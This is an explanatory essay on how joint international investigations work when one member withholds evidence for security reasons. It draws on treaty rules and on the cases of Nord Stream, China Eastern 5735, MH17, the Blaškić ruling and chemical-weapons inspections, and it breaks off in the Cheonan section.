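# Joint investigations when a party withholds key data for security reasons

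## What a joint investigation is and what its members agree to share

A joint investigation is an inquiry into one event by people who answer to two or more states or organisations, meant to produce findings that all of them can share. Governments set them up after air crashes, sabotage, clashes at sea and cross-border crimes, usually because no single government holds all the evidence or because none would accept another's account. An inquiry runs into difficulty when one member, the data holder, controls the records that would settle the matter and refuses to release them on security grounds. These records may be radar tracks, intercepted calls or a cockpit recording. Companies that develop artificial intelligence now hold comparable material, such as logs of what their systems did and results of tests on them, and outside investigators have begun to ask for it.

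Most joint investigations cannot force a sovereign member to hand over anything. Unlike a domestic court, an international commission ordinarily has no officers to send and no judge who could order a search of a member's defence ministry. Investigators' access therefore depends on what the members promised at the start and on the security exemption, the provision that lets a party withhold information whose release it says would harm its security. Few agreements contain a clause with that title. More often the exemption takes the form of a vague verb or a reference to national law, which a first-time reader can easily miss.

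Joint investigations commonly take one of three forms. In a commission of inquiry, states in dispute appoint commissioners to establish the facts. In a safety investigation with foreign participants, one state leads and others join because they registered, built or operated the machine that failed, and they all work to prevent future accidents. In a joint criminal team, prosecutors and police from several countries gather evidence for a trial. The criminal team is probably the riskiest form for a government that wants to keep data secret, because evidence that supports a prosecution may be shown to the defendant's lawyers and presented in open court. Commissioners can report to the governments that appointed them and keep their papers closed.

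### Three founding agreements

The states that met at The Hague in 1899 gave the commission of inquiry its treaty form. Article 9 of the University of Minnesota's text of the *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* recommends commissions for disputes about facts "involving neither honour nor vital interests", which excludes many of the cases in which secrecy would matter. Under Article 12, the parties agree to supply the commission, "as fully as they may think possible", with everything it needs to understand the facts. Each party judges for itself how much is possible, so a party that supplies very little has not obviously broken its promise. The treaty's rules are slightly firmer for arbitration, in which judges chosen by the parties decide a dispute. Under Article 44, an arbitral tribunal can require a party to produce papers and, if the party refuses, "takes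 note of it". This does not compel the party to produce the papers, but it does put the refusal on record, and the articles on commissions of inquiry have no equivalent provision.

Delegates returned to The Hague in 1907 and kept the phrase, but added a good deal of procedure around it. It appears in Article 23 of the Centre for International Law's *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, an English translation of the authoritative French. The commission may ask either side for explanations and information (Article 22). Each side hands over the documents that it "considers useful for ascertaining the truth" (Article 19), which again lets the holder choose what to share. Commissioners who want to visit a site need permission from the state whose territory it is on. The parties accept a stricter duty over witnesses and undertake to use whatever means their own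 law gives them to make witnesses appear.

Under Article 24, when the commission seeks evidence in the territory of a third state, one with no part in the dispute, that state may refuse only if it considers that compliance would impair its sovereign rights or its safety. A party to the dispute needs no reason to refuse, presumably because the drafters expected states that had volunteered for an inquiry to cooperate with it. The convention does offer some reassurance to a party worried about disclosure, because the proceedings are secret and the commission can publish its minutes and documents only with the parties' consent. Article 17 makes all these rules of procedure defaults, so two governments can agree to a stricter duty to share.

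Air accident investigations follow a standing rulebook, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, instead of a treaty for each case. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains it. The state where the aircraft came down leads the investigation. The states that registered, operated, designed and manufactured the aircraft may each send an accredited representative, a qualified person who takes part on that state's behalf. Paragraph 4.6 of ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) obliges those other states to give the lead state, as soon as possible, any relevant information they have about the aircraft and its crew, and the sentence imposing this duty contains no security exception.

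The exceptions to the annex come from the Chicago Convention itself. Article 26 commits the lead state to ICAO's procedure only "in so far as its laws permit", and Article 38 lets a state depart from an annex if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When ICAO's Council adopted the annex in 1951, it named three duties that no state could drop in an accident under Article 26: to hold an inquiry, to let the state of registry appoint observers, and to send that state the report and findings. The last two protect the state of registry, so they do little when an aircraft crashes in the country where it is registered.

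Annex 13 also does not guarantee foreign investigators access to evidence when the lead state does nothing. Another state with a stake in the accident may ask to take over the investigation, and if the lead state does not reply within 30 days, the requesting state should go ahead "with such information as is available". Under a note to the same paragraph, the request does not necessarily give that state any right of access to the site, the wreckage or other evidence on the lead state's territory.

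Publication is limited separately. Standard 5.12 of the annex restricts the use of certain investigation records for purposes other than safety. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains that people speak to safety investigators voluntarily, and that such information would become harder to get if it could be used for other purposes. Before a protected record goes to anyone else, a "competent authority" weighs the competing public interests and decides which should prevail. The rule is sensible, but it means that a body of the state holding the records makes that decision. The lead state may also keep preliminary reports confidential, according to a 2016 ICAO fact sheet. Participating states have one outlet, which the pilots' federation IFALPA describes in its 2026 summary of the annex. If the lead state does not promptly publish a final report or an interim statement,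 they may ask for its written consent to release a statement on the safety issues. They should release one if the lead state consents or does not reply within 30 days, but the lead state can block the release by refusing.

ICAO has since tightened the text. On 27 March 2026 it announced that its Council had approved an amendment requiring that accident investigation authorities have unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay, starting on 23 November 2028. New guidance on conflicts of interest suggests that a state might delegate the investigation or invite ICAO and third states to observe. The amendment will help an investigator whose own country's police or military withhold evidence. It will help a foreign participant less, because delegation and outside observers remain measures that a state "may" take.

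Joint criminal investigation teams in the European Union work under a third kind of agreement, which the participating states negotiate for a single case. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, supports them with a template. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Model Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Investigation Team* (2022) lists the laws that can serve as a team's legal basis, starting with Article 13 of a 2000 convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Resolution on a Model agreement* (2016) describes the template as non-binding. EU governments declared in a resolution in the Official Journal of the European Union (2010) that a team's main objective is to obtain information and evidence about the crime. That objective leaves little room for a member that wants to withhold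 its files, so such a state has to negotiate narrower terms before it signs, or stay out.

### What data holders protect and how they withhold

Governments that refuse to share data usually claim to be protecting one of a few things. The first is sensor capability. A sonar recording reveals roughly where the microphone was and how faint a sound it can pick up, and gaps in radar tracks can show where coverage is missing. The second is sources. An intercepted call reveals that someone was listening, and an informant's report may contain a detail that only a few people knew. The third is information about weaknesses, since records of an attack can help the next attacker until the victim has fixed the weaknesses they expose. The last is information from an ally who supplied it on condition that it not be passed on. The government holding it may be willing to release it but need the ally's permission.

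In most of these cases, releasing the raw record is much more dangerous than releasing the conclusion it supports. For example, it may be harmless to say that a ship was above a pipe at two in the morning, but harmful to release the track that proves it. Protected access arrangements, which let investigators learn from data that the holder does not release, depend on this difference in risk.

A party can withhold data in several ways. The most honest is to refuse openly, because everyone can see the refusal and dispute it. A party can also redact a document, removing passages before others see it. If it doesn't explain the cuts, readers can't tell whether they hide the name of an informant or of a minister who ignored the informant. Or the party can supply a summary instead of the raw data. The summary may be accurate but still omit a measurement that another expert would have wanted to check.

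Delay is the least risky way for a party to withhold data, because there is no decision for anyone to appeal and an open investigation always supplies a reason to wait. Annex 13 calls for a final report within twelve months where possible and a statement on each anniversary after that. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says that a significant number of air accident investigations remain open-ended, with interim statements missing or repetitive. Investigators had published a final report for only 48% of accidents since 2018, according to figures from the airlines' association IATA cited in Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*. That figure is not a measure of secrecy, since some of the accidents were recent and small investigation offices are often short of staff. But with so many reports unpublished, one that a government is deliberately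 holding back does not stand out.

A holder may also claim that the records no longer exist. This is often true, because recorders overwrite old data and organisations delete old files on a schedule. It is also the hardest claim to test, because an outsider has to confirm that something does not exist.

Outsiders struggle to tell a real security reason from embarrassment because both lead officials to act the same way. An official protecting a secret sensor will refuse to share the data, cite national security and decline to elaborate, since a proper explanation would disclose the sensor. An official whose agency made a serious mistake will do the same. Often one ministry both decides what is secret and answers for the failure that disclosure would expose, and both motives can apply to the same file. Outsiders may get a hint from how specific the stated reason is and whether the holder offers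 the substance in another form. The two cases below show how useful such hints are.

### Sweden and the Nord Stream explosions

In September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run along the Baltic seabed from Russia to Germany. The Local (2024) reported that four large leaks were found off the Danish island of Bornholm and that seismic institutes had recorded two underwater explosions just before. Denmark, Germany and Sweden all had reasons to investigate, and Eurojust proposed a joint team.

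Sweden declined to join the joint team. Mats Ljungqvist, the Swedish prosecutor on the case, told Reuters that joining would involve legal agreements requiring Sweden to share confidential material from its own inquiry, some of it "subject to confidentiality directly linked to national security" (Euronews, 2022). He added that Sweden was already cooperating with Denmark and Germany.

Sweden objected to a standing obligation but continued to cooperate without one. This suits the data holder, which can choose what to offer instead of having to justify each thing it withholds, as a team agreement would have required. Its partners may never learn what else it has. The model agreement is not binding, so the three countries could in principle have negotiated a team agreement that exempted Swedish defence material. Ljungqvist's published remarks do not explain why that would not have worked.

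The Swedish inquiry ended in February 2024. The Swedish Prosecution Authority wrote in *The prosecutor closes the Swedish investigation concerning gross sabotage against Nord Stream* that the inquiry's primary purpose had been to establish whether Swedish citizens had taken part and whether anyone had used Swedish territory for the attack. The authority concluded that Swedish jurisdiction did not apply. The security service, Säpo, said at the same time that the sabotage had not targeted Sweden and did not threaten national security, The Local reported. The German investigation continued, but Ljungqvist would not describe what Sweden had given the Germans, citing the secrecy of international legal cooperation.

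Säpo's statement that the attack was no threat to national security is consistent with the 2022 refusal, because evidence about an attack can be sensitive even if the attack itself was harmless to Sweden. Ljungqvist's investigators analysed a large number of ship movements, and if part of that material came from naval surveillance, sharing it would have revealed what the Swedish navy can see in the Baltic. A political motive would explain the refusal equally well. Sweden was applying to join NATO at the time, and a joint report that pointed at a friendly government would have been very unwelcome in Stockholm. The public record does not show which explanation is right, and both may be.

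### China Eastern flight 5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. China led the investigation because the crash happened there, and it was also the state of registry and of the operator. Americans took part because the aircraft and engines were American. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* recounts that Chinese officials at first promised transparency, invited the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing and the engine maker to take part, and sent the two damaged flight recorders to Washington for analysis.

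After a month, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) issued preliminary findings that the aircraft was airworthy, the weather was good, the cargo was safe, and the crew had made no distress call. In May 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US officials believed someone in the cockpit had crashed the plane on purpose, a claim the Chinese authorities dismissed as misleading. In a short statement in 2023, the CAAC described the case as "very complicated and very rare", and its 2024 statement contained nothing new.

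In 2025 the CAAC refused a public request for an update, citing risks to "national security and social stability". The aviation blog Live and Let's Fly identifies the legal ground as Articles 14 and 36(3) of China's regulations on the disclosure of government information. The usual reasons for secrecy don't fit this refusal well, because the 737-800 is a civil aircraft used worldwide, its recorder is not a military sensor, and a foreign laboratory had already read the data. "Social stability" is a much broader ground, which would include public anger at an airline or a regulator. There are better reasons to keep some of the material private, especially the voices of the crew in their last minutes, which safety investigators everywhere treat with care. Those reasons would justify withholding the recording, but they hardly justify the absence of any final report.

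China's refusal also differed from Sweden's in that it kept findings from the public rather than material from fellow investigators. The NTSB, which took part in China's investigation, had a copy of much of the evidence in its own files. US law protects the NTSB's records of a foreign investigation only until the lead state publishes its final report or two years after the accident, whichever comes first. That protection expired in March 2024.

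Around the start of May 2026, the NTSB released the flight recorder data in response to a freedom of information request, which a Chinese citizen had filed, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un avion ar fi fost prăbușit intenționat în China*. Fliegerfaust's blog post *China Eastern MU5735* notes that the central document was dated 1 July 2022, so the finding was nearly four years old. At 29,000 feet, the fuel switches of both engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff", and the engines had then slowed. A pilot has to lift each switch before moving it, which is meant to prevent accidental movement. The data recorder stopped at about 26,000 feet, when the aircraft's generators lost power. Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch* explains that the cockpit voice recorder has a battery and can run for at least ten minutes longer, so it probably recorded much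 of what followed.

According to Sofokleous10's *Νέα δεδομένα για τη συντριβή Boeing 737 στην Κίνα* (2026), the NTSB recovered four audio files from the voice recorder, passed them to the Chinese authorities and kept no copies, so nobody outside China can check the recordings.

Experts disagree about how much the release settles. In CNN's *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, Regan (2026) quoted the safety analyst David Soucie, who argued that someone had moved the switches by hand and that a crew who had done so in error would have tried to move them back. Tony Stanton of the consultancy Strategic Air, cited by Sofokleous10, was more careful. He said that a double mechanical failure does not easily explain the sequence and that human action fits it better, but that the data neither prove intent nor identify a person. The evidence seems to support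 no more than that. Some news reports went further, including one in the San Mateo Daily Journal that said the data suggested a struggle in the cockpit, based on graphs in which the two pilots' controls appear to move against each other. Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash* notes that neither the NTSB nor the CAAC has publicly confirmed a struggle. China had still not published a final report in early May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (2026).

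### Terms to settle before work starts

Both cases depended on terms that the members could have discussed at the start, before anyone knew whom the evidence would hurt. Once that is known, the party with embarrassing records has a strong incentive to read the agreement narrowly.

The first term the members agree on is the scope of the investigation. Under Article 10 of the 1907 Hague Convention, the parties define the facts that the commission will examine. A precise list protects both sides, because without one, members may be answering different questions. Sweden's prosecutors mainly asked whether Swedish citizens or territory were involved in the Nord Stream explosions, so they could close their case once they had an answer, while Germany was still investigating who blew up the pipelines.

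An agreement to share "all relevant information" is weak because the holder decides what is relevant. It is better to name the kinds of record, such as recorder data, radar tracks or message logs, and the dates they must cover. The agreement should also specify who decides whether the security exemption applies, and require a holder that invokes it to list what it is withholding, at least by category. The other parties can then negotiate another way to learn the substance of those records, which they could not do if they did not know the records existed.

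Annex 13 gives custody of the wreckage and its contents to the state where the crash happened. For flight 5735, that left one government with the only known copies of the audio. Under the Hague rules of 1907, a commission's archives go to a neutral registry once the inquiry is over. A modern agreement could place a sealed copy of the recording with a neutral registry on the first day. If the holder won't agree to that, it can deposit a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different string, so if the partners ever got access to the recording, they could at least check that it was the original.

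A party that holds data will want to make any redactions itself and will usually be allowed to. The other members can still ask it to mark every redaction, give a reason for each, and let someone both sides accept read the redacted material.

Members must also agree on how to adopt findings. A unanimity rule would let the party that holds the data veto findings as well as control the evidence. The 1899 Hague text requires all the commissioners to sign the report and makes no provision for a refusal. The drafters addressed this problem in 1907. Under the Centre for International Law's copy of that text, the commissioners decide by majority, and a refusal to sign is noted in the report without affecting its validity. Annex 13 leaves the final report to the lead state, but participating states may append comments.

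The last item is reopening the investigation, which the Hague articles on commissions of inquiry don't cover. Negotiators could borrow the 1899 convention's rule for arbitration, in Article 55. It lets parties reserve in advance the right to seek revision of an award if a new fact emerges that would have been decisive and that neither the tribunal nor the party requesting revision knew at the time. A state that withheld a decisive record could not use such a clause, because it knew the fact all along, but the states it withheld the record from could. The parties also have to set a time limit for such requests, and for flight 5735 a limit of less than four years would have been too short.

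## Getting the substance of secret data without its release

The holder of secret data can give investigators protected access by letting one agreed person read the file, publishing a summary without the secrets, opening a reading room, answering questions in writing, or admitting inspectors to a site after covering the sensitive equipment. Each arrangement leaves the holder some control, such as over which papers to show or how to word an answer. Investigators therefore need to work out what the holder could have hidden without breaking the agreed terms.

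### Readers, summaries and written answers

A trusted reader is someone both sides accept who reads some or all of the original secret material and reports what it supports. Everyone else sees only the reader's conclusion. A good reader can tell whether a public claim matches the documents behind it and whether the holder dropped an awkward qualification. It is much harder to tell whether the file is complete, because the holder chose what to put in it. The others also have to trust the reader's competence. A lawyer can confirm that an analyst's memo describes a missile launch, but probably can't tell whether the analyst interpreted the sensor data correctly. If someone later disputes the conclusion, the reader can't defend it by quoting the file.

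Declassified summaries burden the holder less and give everybody the same text to read. Defence lawyers, journalists and other governments can compare a summary with the wreckage and the photographs, but not with the record it summarises. Its usefulness therefore depends on its details. Other evidence may disprove a stated time, place or type of weapon, but nobody can test an expression of "high confidence" that a certain party was responsible without seeing the file.

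When the holder opens a reading room on its own premises, investigators can read the records there but can't take copies. They can follow references between documents and ask for any that are missing, so they are more likely to notice a gap than if they had only a summary. The holder still controls the pace and chooses which records they see. The arrangement works least well for technical data, because investigators can read a memo in the room but can't easily recalculate a radar track there. Colleagues who were not in the room cannot repeat the work.

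Written questions are the weakest way to get the substance of secret data, as a Dutch study of Ukraine's airspace showed. Its researchers asked why airliners were still flying over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Ukraine and Russia would answer only in writing. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2021), the record of a debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the MP De Roon listed the consequences. Neither country let the researchers talk to its officials and specialists. The answers came through diplomatic channels, so the researchers could not press a point, and they could not confirm that the people answering knew how the decisions had been made. The replies were also so slow that there was little time for further questions.

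The researchers reported that they had not found enough facts to show that the responsible Ukrainian authorities were well aware of a threat at higher altitudes. De Roon complained that this proved "we can't really establish anything". His complaint was reasonable, because officials could have given the same answers whether they knew a great deal or nothing. Written questions work better when they are narrow, because a holder that gives a false number or date has told a definite lie, which someone may later expose.

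### The American satellite evidence on flight MH17

The MH17 case involved several of these forms. A missile killed all 298 people aboard the airliner on 17 July 2014, and an international Joint Investigation Team, which included the Netherlands and Australia, took on the criminal inquiry. Three days after the crash, the US Secretary of State said that the United States had detected a launch and that its trajectory led to the aircraft. US intelligence released satellite images on 22 July, according to VOA. In a Facebook post, the US embassy in Ukraine also claimed to have seen the missile strike, but it gave national security as its reason for not releasing images, Courthouse News reported. Everyone therefore knew that a record of the launch existed, whereas investigators usually can't be sure that a secret file exists.

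A Dutch government document from the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, describes data from American security services that might reveal a missile's path. The US first shared the data confidentially with the Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, which then studied with prosecutors how they could use American state secrets in a criminal case. Sharing the data between intelligence services did not make it evidence, and the investigation team still had no satellite images of the launch.

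The US then produced a declassified summary. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* reports that it came in writing from a representative of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. The representative wrote that US intelligence had detected the launch of an SA-11, the Western name for a Buk missile, about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne when the aircraft lost contact. The summary is good by the standard above because it commits the US to a time, a weapon and a rough location.

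The US let one Dutch official, the national prosecutor responsible for counterterrorism and the intelligence services, check the written statement. American officials briefed him in the United States and showed him various classified and unclassified documents, but not all of the underlying research data and metadata. He reported that the sources he consulted supported the statement.

Dutch law gives a prosecutor this task for Dutch intelligence, on better terms. A 2017 statute entitles a designated prosecutor to see all the information needed to assess whether a Dutch intelligence notice is accurate (Wolffenbuttel, 2021, *MH-17 Trial*). The Americans offered a similar check as an exception, and they chose the documents. The reader could therefore confirm that US officials held papers consistent with their public claim, but not that the sensor had recorded what the papers described. The US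 and the prosecution accepted him because he worked for the service prosecuting the case, but the defence had no say in choosing him. The prosecutors were open about the missing data and told the court to take it into account.

The trial began in March 2020. None of the four defendants ever came to court, and only one, Oleg Pulatov, was represented by lawyers. The New Daily (2020) reported that in June the prosecutors told the judges the US could provide nothing beyond the written statement and the confidential briefing. The presiding judge, Hendrik Steenhuis, asked whether anyone had requested satellite images since 2016, and nobody had. He also asked whether the US was willing to declassify its imagery of the launch, according to The Irish Times' *US willingness to declassify missile footage queried in Dutch court*.

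The court approved a new request, and the investigating judge, a magistrate who gathers evidence for the trial judges, asked the US to supply the images or at least let someone view them, with conditions if necessary. The Americans referred back to their 2016 memorandum and cited an "obligation to protect intelligence sources and methods", as the MP Piri told the Tweede Kamer in June 2021, so the judge got less than the prosecutor had.

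The American reason for secrecy is believable. The prosecutors argued that an enemy who understands an early warning system can get around it, and Wolffenbuttel describes how Bosnian Serbs in the 1990s waited for weather that would hide them from satellites. This explains why the US would not put sensor data in a public trial, but it does not explain very well why a judge could not privately read the papers that a prosecutor had already read. The Americans may have feared that anything the judge saw would end up in a file open to the defence.

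In the end the court managed without the American material. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the judges found that a Buk missile fired from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi, south of Snizhne, had brought down the aircraft. The summary that the court read aloud lists the evidence for this:

- photographs of the smoke trail
- an eyewitness known as M58
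- satellite images of the field
- intercepted calls and phone mast data
- photographs and videos of the launcher
- missile fragments from the wreckage and from a crew member's body

The list does not include the American launch detection. The satellite images on which the court relied show the field on 16, 20 and 21 July. A dark triangular patch, with tracks more than three metres wide leading into it, appeared between 16 and 20 July. The dates match images that investigators had obtained through Geoserve, a commercial supplier. Geoserve had no image of the launch site from 17 July, and clouds obscured the site on the next two days. So the court saw the field before and after the launch and did not need a picture of the launch itself. The American statement agrees with the court's finding on the weapon and the general location, but the court, in its spoken account, did not rely on the statement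 to prove either.

When the Dutch Public Prosecution Service asked for the satellite images that Russia had shown at a press conference in July 2014, Russia supplied low-resolution digital versions. The Service asked for the original files and received nothing. In March 2020 the Russian authorities replied that they had not kept the imagery of Zaroshchenske, the village that Pulatov's defence put forward as the real launch area. A low-resolution copy lets an investigator see what the holder claims the picture shows, but it makes alterations harder to detect.

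The judges also considered claims from Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. They accepted that the company knew the weapon, but because it had an interest in the outcome, they required its findings to be completely clear, transparent and verifiable. They held that the findings did not meet this standard. It would have been hard for the American statement to meet it either, because the sensor data was secret, so the prosecutors were wise to build a case that did not depend on that statement.

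### The Yugoslavia tribunal's rules

The MH17 judges could only ask the United States for its data, but the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council created to try war crimes, could order states to produce theirs. The ICTY still needed governments to volunteer intelligence it didn't know to ask for, and its rules of procedure covered both ordered and volunteered information.

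Under Rule 70, a government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely to help generate new evidence, and the prosecutor could not disclose the information or its origin without the government's consent. For example, if an intercepted call revealed the site of a mass grave, the prosecutor could keep the call secret, send a team to dig, and present the findings in court. To use the call itself as evidence, the prosecutor would need the government's consent and would have to show the call to the accused first. Wolffenbuttel notes that Article 54 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, contains a similar arrangement.

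The rule appeals to a nervous government because the secret never has to be used as proof. The new evidence can be used without it, and the other side can challenge that evidence in the usual way. But the provider still controls everything else in the confidential file, which may include details that would help the accused.

The tribunal's power to give orders came to a test in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. In January 1997 a judge ordered Croatia and its defence minister to produce documents. Croatia replied that only a state can determine its own security needs, and cited the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice had merely taken note when Britain withheld papers on grounds of naval secrecy. (What a court may infer from a refusal like Britain's is a separate matter.)

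In the ICTY's *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997), the appeal judges rejected the argument for three reasons. First, the rule behind the Corfu request did not oblige a state to comply, whereas Article 29 of the tribunal's statute did. Second, Article 29 contained no security exception, and the Security Council had adopted the statute under its enforcement powers, which can reach into a state's domestic affairs. Third, military documents often prove or disprove a commander's guilt, so a blanket right to withhold them could defeat the tribunal's purpose.

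Croatia nevertheless won on a narrower point. The judges quashed the original order because it was a subpoena, which carries a threat of punishment, and the tribunal could not threaten a state. It also could not give binding orders to an official acting for the state. It could, however, address a binding order to Croatia itself. If Croatia disobeyed, the tribunal could make a formal finding and ask its president to send that finding to the Security Council.

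The judges then suggested how a trial chamber might protect genuine secrets:

1. The chamber considers whether the state has cooperated in good faith.
2. One judge of the chamber reads the documents in private with only the state present, and nobody makes a transcript. The state supplies certified translations, so that the tribunal's translators never see the papers.
3. The judge returns documents that are irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than the security interest. They never enter the tribunal's files.
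4. The state may black out parts of the remaining documents if a senior official signs a statement explaining why.
5. In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith may keep back one or two very sensitive documents of little relevance. The responsible minister must swear to having read each one personally, summarise its content, and explain why it matters little to the trial and why the state wants to withhold it. If the judge is not persuaded, the chamber can make a finding of non-compliance.

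Omissions are easier to spot under this procedure than in the reading the US gave the Dutch prosecutor, because the judge starts from an order that specifies documents and the state has to account for each one it withholds. A state can still deny that a document exists, and in the fifth step the judge is also asked to accept a minister's description of a document without having read it. Karibi-Whyte (1997), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Adolphus G. Karibi-Whyte*, agreed with the rest of the ruling but not with these methods for testing a state's claim.

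The tribunal later adopted Rule 54 bis, which governs orders to states and lets a state object that producing a document would harm its national security. A party requesting an order must first have taken reasonable steps to get the documents from the state, and the tribunal meant to issue orders only when really necessary, according to *Orders to States for producing documents or information*, a digest from the IRMCT, the court that inherited the tribunal's work.

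Legal authority did not bring quick results. According to an ICTY press release, a trial chamber ordered Croatia on 30 January 1998 to disclose specified documents within four weeks, and Croatia asked for a review. On 26 February, more than a year after the first subpoena, the appeal judges suspended the order and sent it back to the trial chamber, the Croatian news agency Hina (1998) reported.

### Covering the secrets and opening the doors

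Inspectors of chemical plants face a physical version of the same problem. A factory or military base may contain trade secrets or weapons that have nothing to do with poison gas but that the state doesn't want foreigners to see. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lets any member request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site where it suspects a violation. The inspected state cannot refuse the visit, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see inside, which the convention calls managed access. The detailed rules are in a verification annex, which the US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says has the same legal force as the main text.

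Before the inspectors enter a sensitive area, staff may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, and log off the computers. The state may also limit chemical analysis of samples to checking for the chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products. The inspectors can then learn that a vat holds no nerve agent without learning its contents.

The state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might, for instance, lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The Hague conventions on commissions of inquiry put no comparable burden on a party that withholds something.

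Random selection is used when a building has too many sensitive rooms to open them all. The two sides agree on a number, and the inspectors choose which rooms to enter. Suppose a building has 40 rooms and the inspectors may pick ten. If one room hides evidence of a violation, they have a 25% chance of finding it. If four rooms do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 70%, because the probability of missing all four is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or roughly 30%. The method therefore catches large violations well but often misses small ones. These odds no longer hold if the state learns the choice early enough to move things, or can declare a chosen room off limits.

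Managed access lets inspectors choose some of what they examine without the holder controlling the choice, which readers of a secret file often can't do. It works best for finding out whether something is present now. It is less useful for finding out what happened in a room last year, because the holder has had plenty of time to clean it.

### Evidence that one side cannot see

All these arrangements face the objection that people cannot contest evidence they are not allowed to see. Wolffenbuttel, who once apprenticed at the firm defending Pulatov, argues that foreign secret evidence should be used only to find public evidence unless the defence can verify it. He bases this on the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which includes the right to test the reliability of witnesses. Pulatov's counsel added that the Netherlands and the US had a treaty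 restricting the use of confidential material in a public trial.

The objection is strong because the accused party often asks the best questions. Pulatov's experts might have asked how far off "about six kilometres" could be, or whether the sensor ever mistook other fire for a Buk. A neutral reader might not think of either question, and would not know, as a soldier from the area might, that another unit had been in the next field that afternoon.

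Under Rule 70, secret information could not be used as evidence unless the accused had a chance to comment on it. The private reading in *Blaškić* was meant to settle what the state had to produce, and did not let the judges convict on papers the defence had never seen. But a judge trying the case might read secret material that was later excluded, and would then have to disregard it.

The Dutch system separates those roles for witnesses in danger. An examining magistrate decides whether to conceal their identities, and judges who are not hearing the trial review the magistrate's decision, as the District Court of The Hague's *Second decision on appeal regarding threatened witnesses* (2021) explains. The trial judges then decide how much weight to give the statements. As of the 2021 decision, fourteen witnesses in the MH17 case had this protection.

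Partial testing and corroboration can also make up for some of what the defence cannot see. Pulatov's lawyers questioned M58 for several days before the investigating magistrate, with some restrictions to protect him. The District Court of The Hague gave little weight to his recollection of times and distances, but accepted his account of the firing, partly because so much other evidence agreed with it. This approach is sensible, but it helps least when investigators most need the secret record, because they then have little other evidence to check it against.

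A commission or safety investigation does not convict anyone, so it can reasonably make more use than a criminal court of material that some members have not seen. The state it blames will still object to the use of such material. Investigators should therefore ask for a stronger form of access before settling for a weaker one, and know what each lets them check.

| Form of access | Who sees the records | What an investigator can verify | What the investigator must take on trust |
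|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted reader | One agreed person | Whether the documents shown support the holder's claim | That the selection is complete and the reader competent |
| Declassified summary | Nobody outside | Whether its details fit other evidence | That it matches the secret record |
| Reading on the holder's premises | The investigators, without copies | The content of the records and some of the gaps between them | That the holder has put out everything relevant |
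| Written answers | Nobody outside | Whether the answers agree with each other and with outside facts | That the people answering know the file and are honest |
| Managed access | Inspectors, who see uncovered areas and rooms they choose | Whether a particular thing is present in the places they enter | What is under the covers, and that nobody moved anything beforehand |
| Confidential lead (Rule 70) | The prosecutor | The new evidence that the lead produces | That the rest of the confidential file does not contradict it |
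| Private reading by a judge | One judge | Whether each document is relevant and the reason for secrecy sound | That the state has admitted to every document it holds |

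## Reconstructing the event from other evidence

If protected access fails or yields only a summary that nobody can check, investigators can try to establish what happened from evidence the data holder does not control, as the judges did in the MH17 case. A violent event usually leaves traces in several places, and a navy that withholds its radar tracks has no control over a geological institute's instruments on land.

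The work has five steps:

1. List every explanation that could account for the event, including any that would embarrass a member of the investigation.
2. Write down what each explanation should have left behind outside the withheld data.
3. Collect those physical traces, along with records from sensors that the data holder does not operate.
4. Run experiments or computer models where inspection can't decide between explanations.
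5. Report which explanations survive, and which withheld record would separate them.

The second step, predicting the traces each explanation would leave, matters because a trace is useful only if the predictions differ. A torpedo, a mine or a badly cracked keel could each leave a ship in two pieces, so the break alone does not establish the cause. Two pressure pulses about a second apart fit an underwater explosion and very little else. Investigators are tempted to skip this step once they have a favourite explanation, because the predictions then seem obvious. Making the predictions early helps, since people who already believe in a torpedo can attribute almost any dent to one.

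### The Cheonan and its secret records

On the night of 26 March 2010, the South Korean corvette Cheonan broke in two and sank near Baengnyeong Island, close to the disputed sea boundary with North Korea. Forty-six of the 104 people aboard died. South Korea led the investigation, but it also held most of the secret data and withheld records about its own ship. It had an obvious security reason, because North Korea could learn from the records how the South watches the boundary. The navy may also have wanted to avoid embarrassment if an attacker had slipped past it.

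The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS “Cheonan”* (2010) lists 25 experts from ten Korean agencies, 22 military experts, three people recommended by the National Assembly, and 24 foreigners from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Sweden. Foreigners made up about a third of the group. A separate intelligence task force started work on 4 May and examined submarine movements. Its members included the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but not Sweden, which then belonged to no military alliance.

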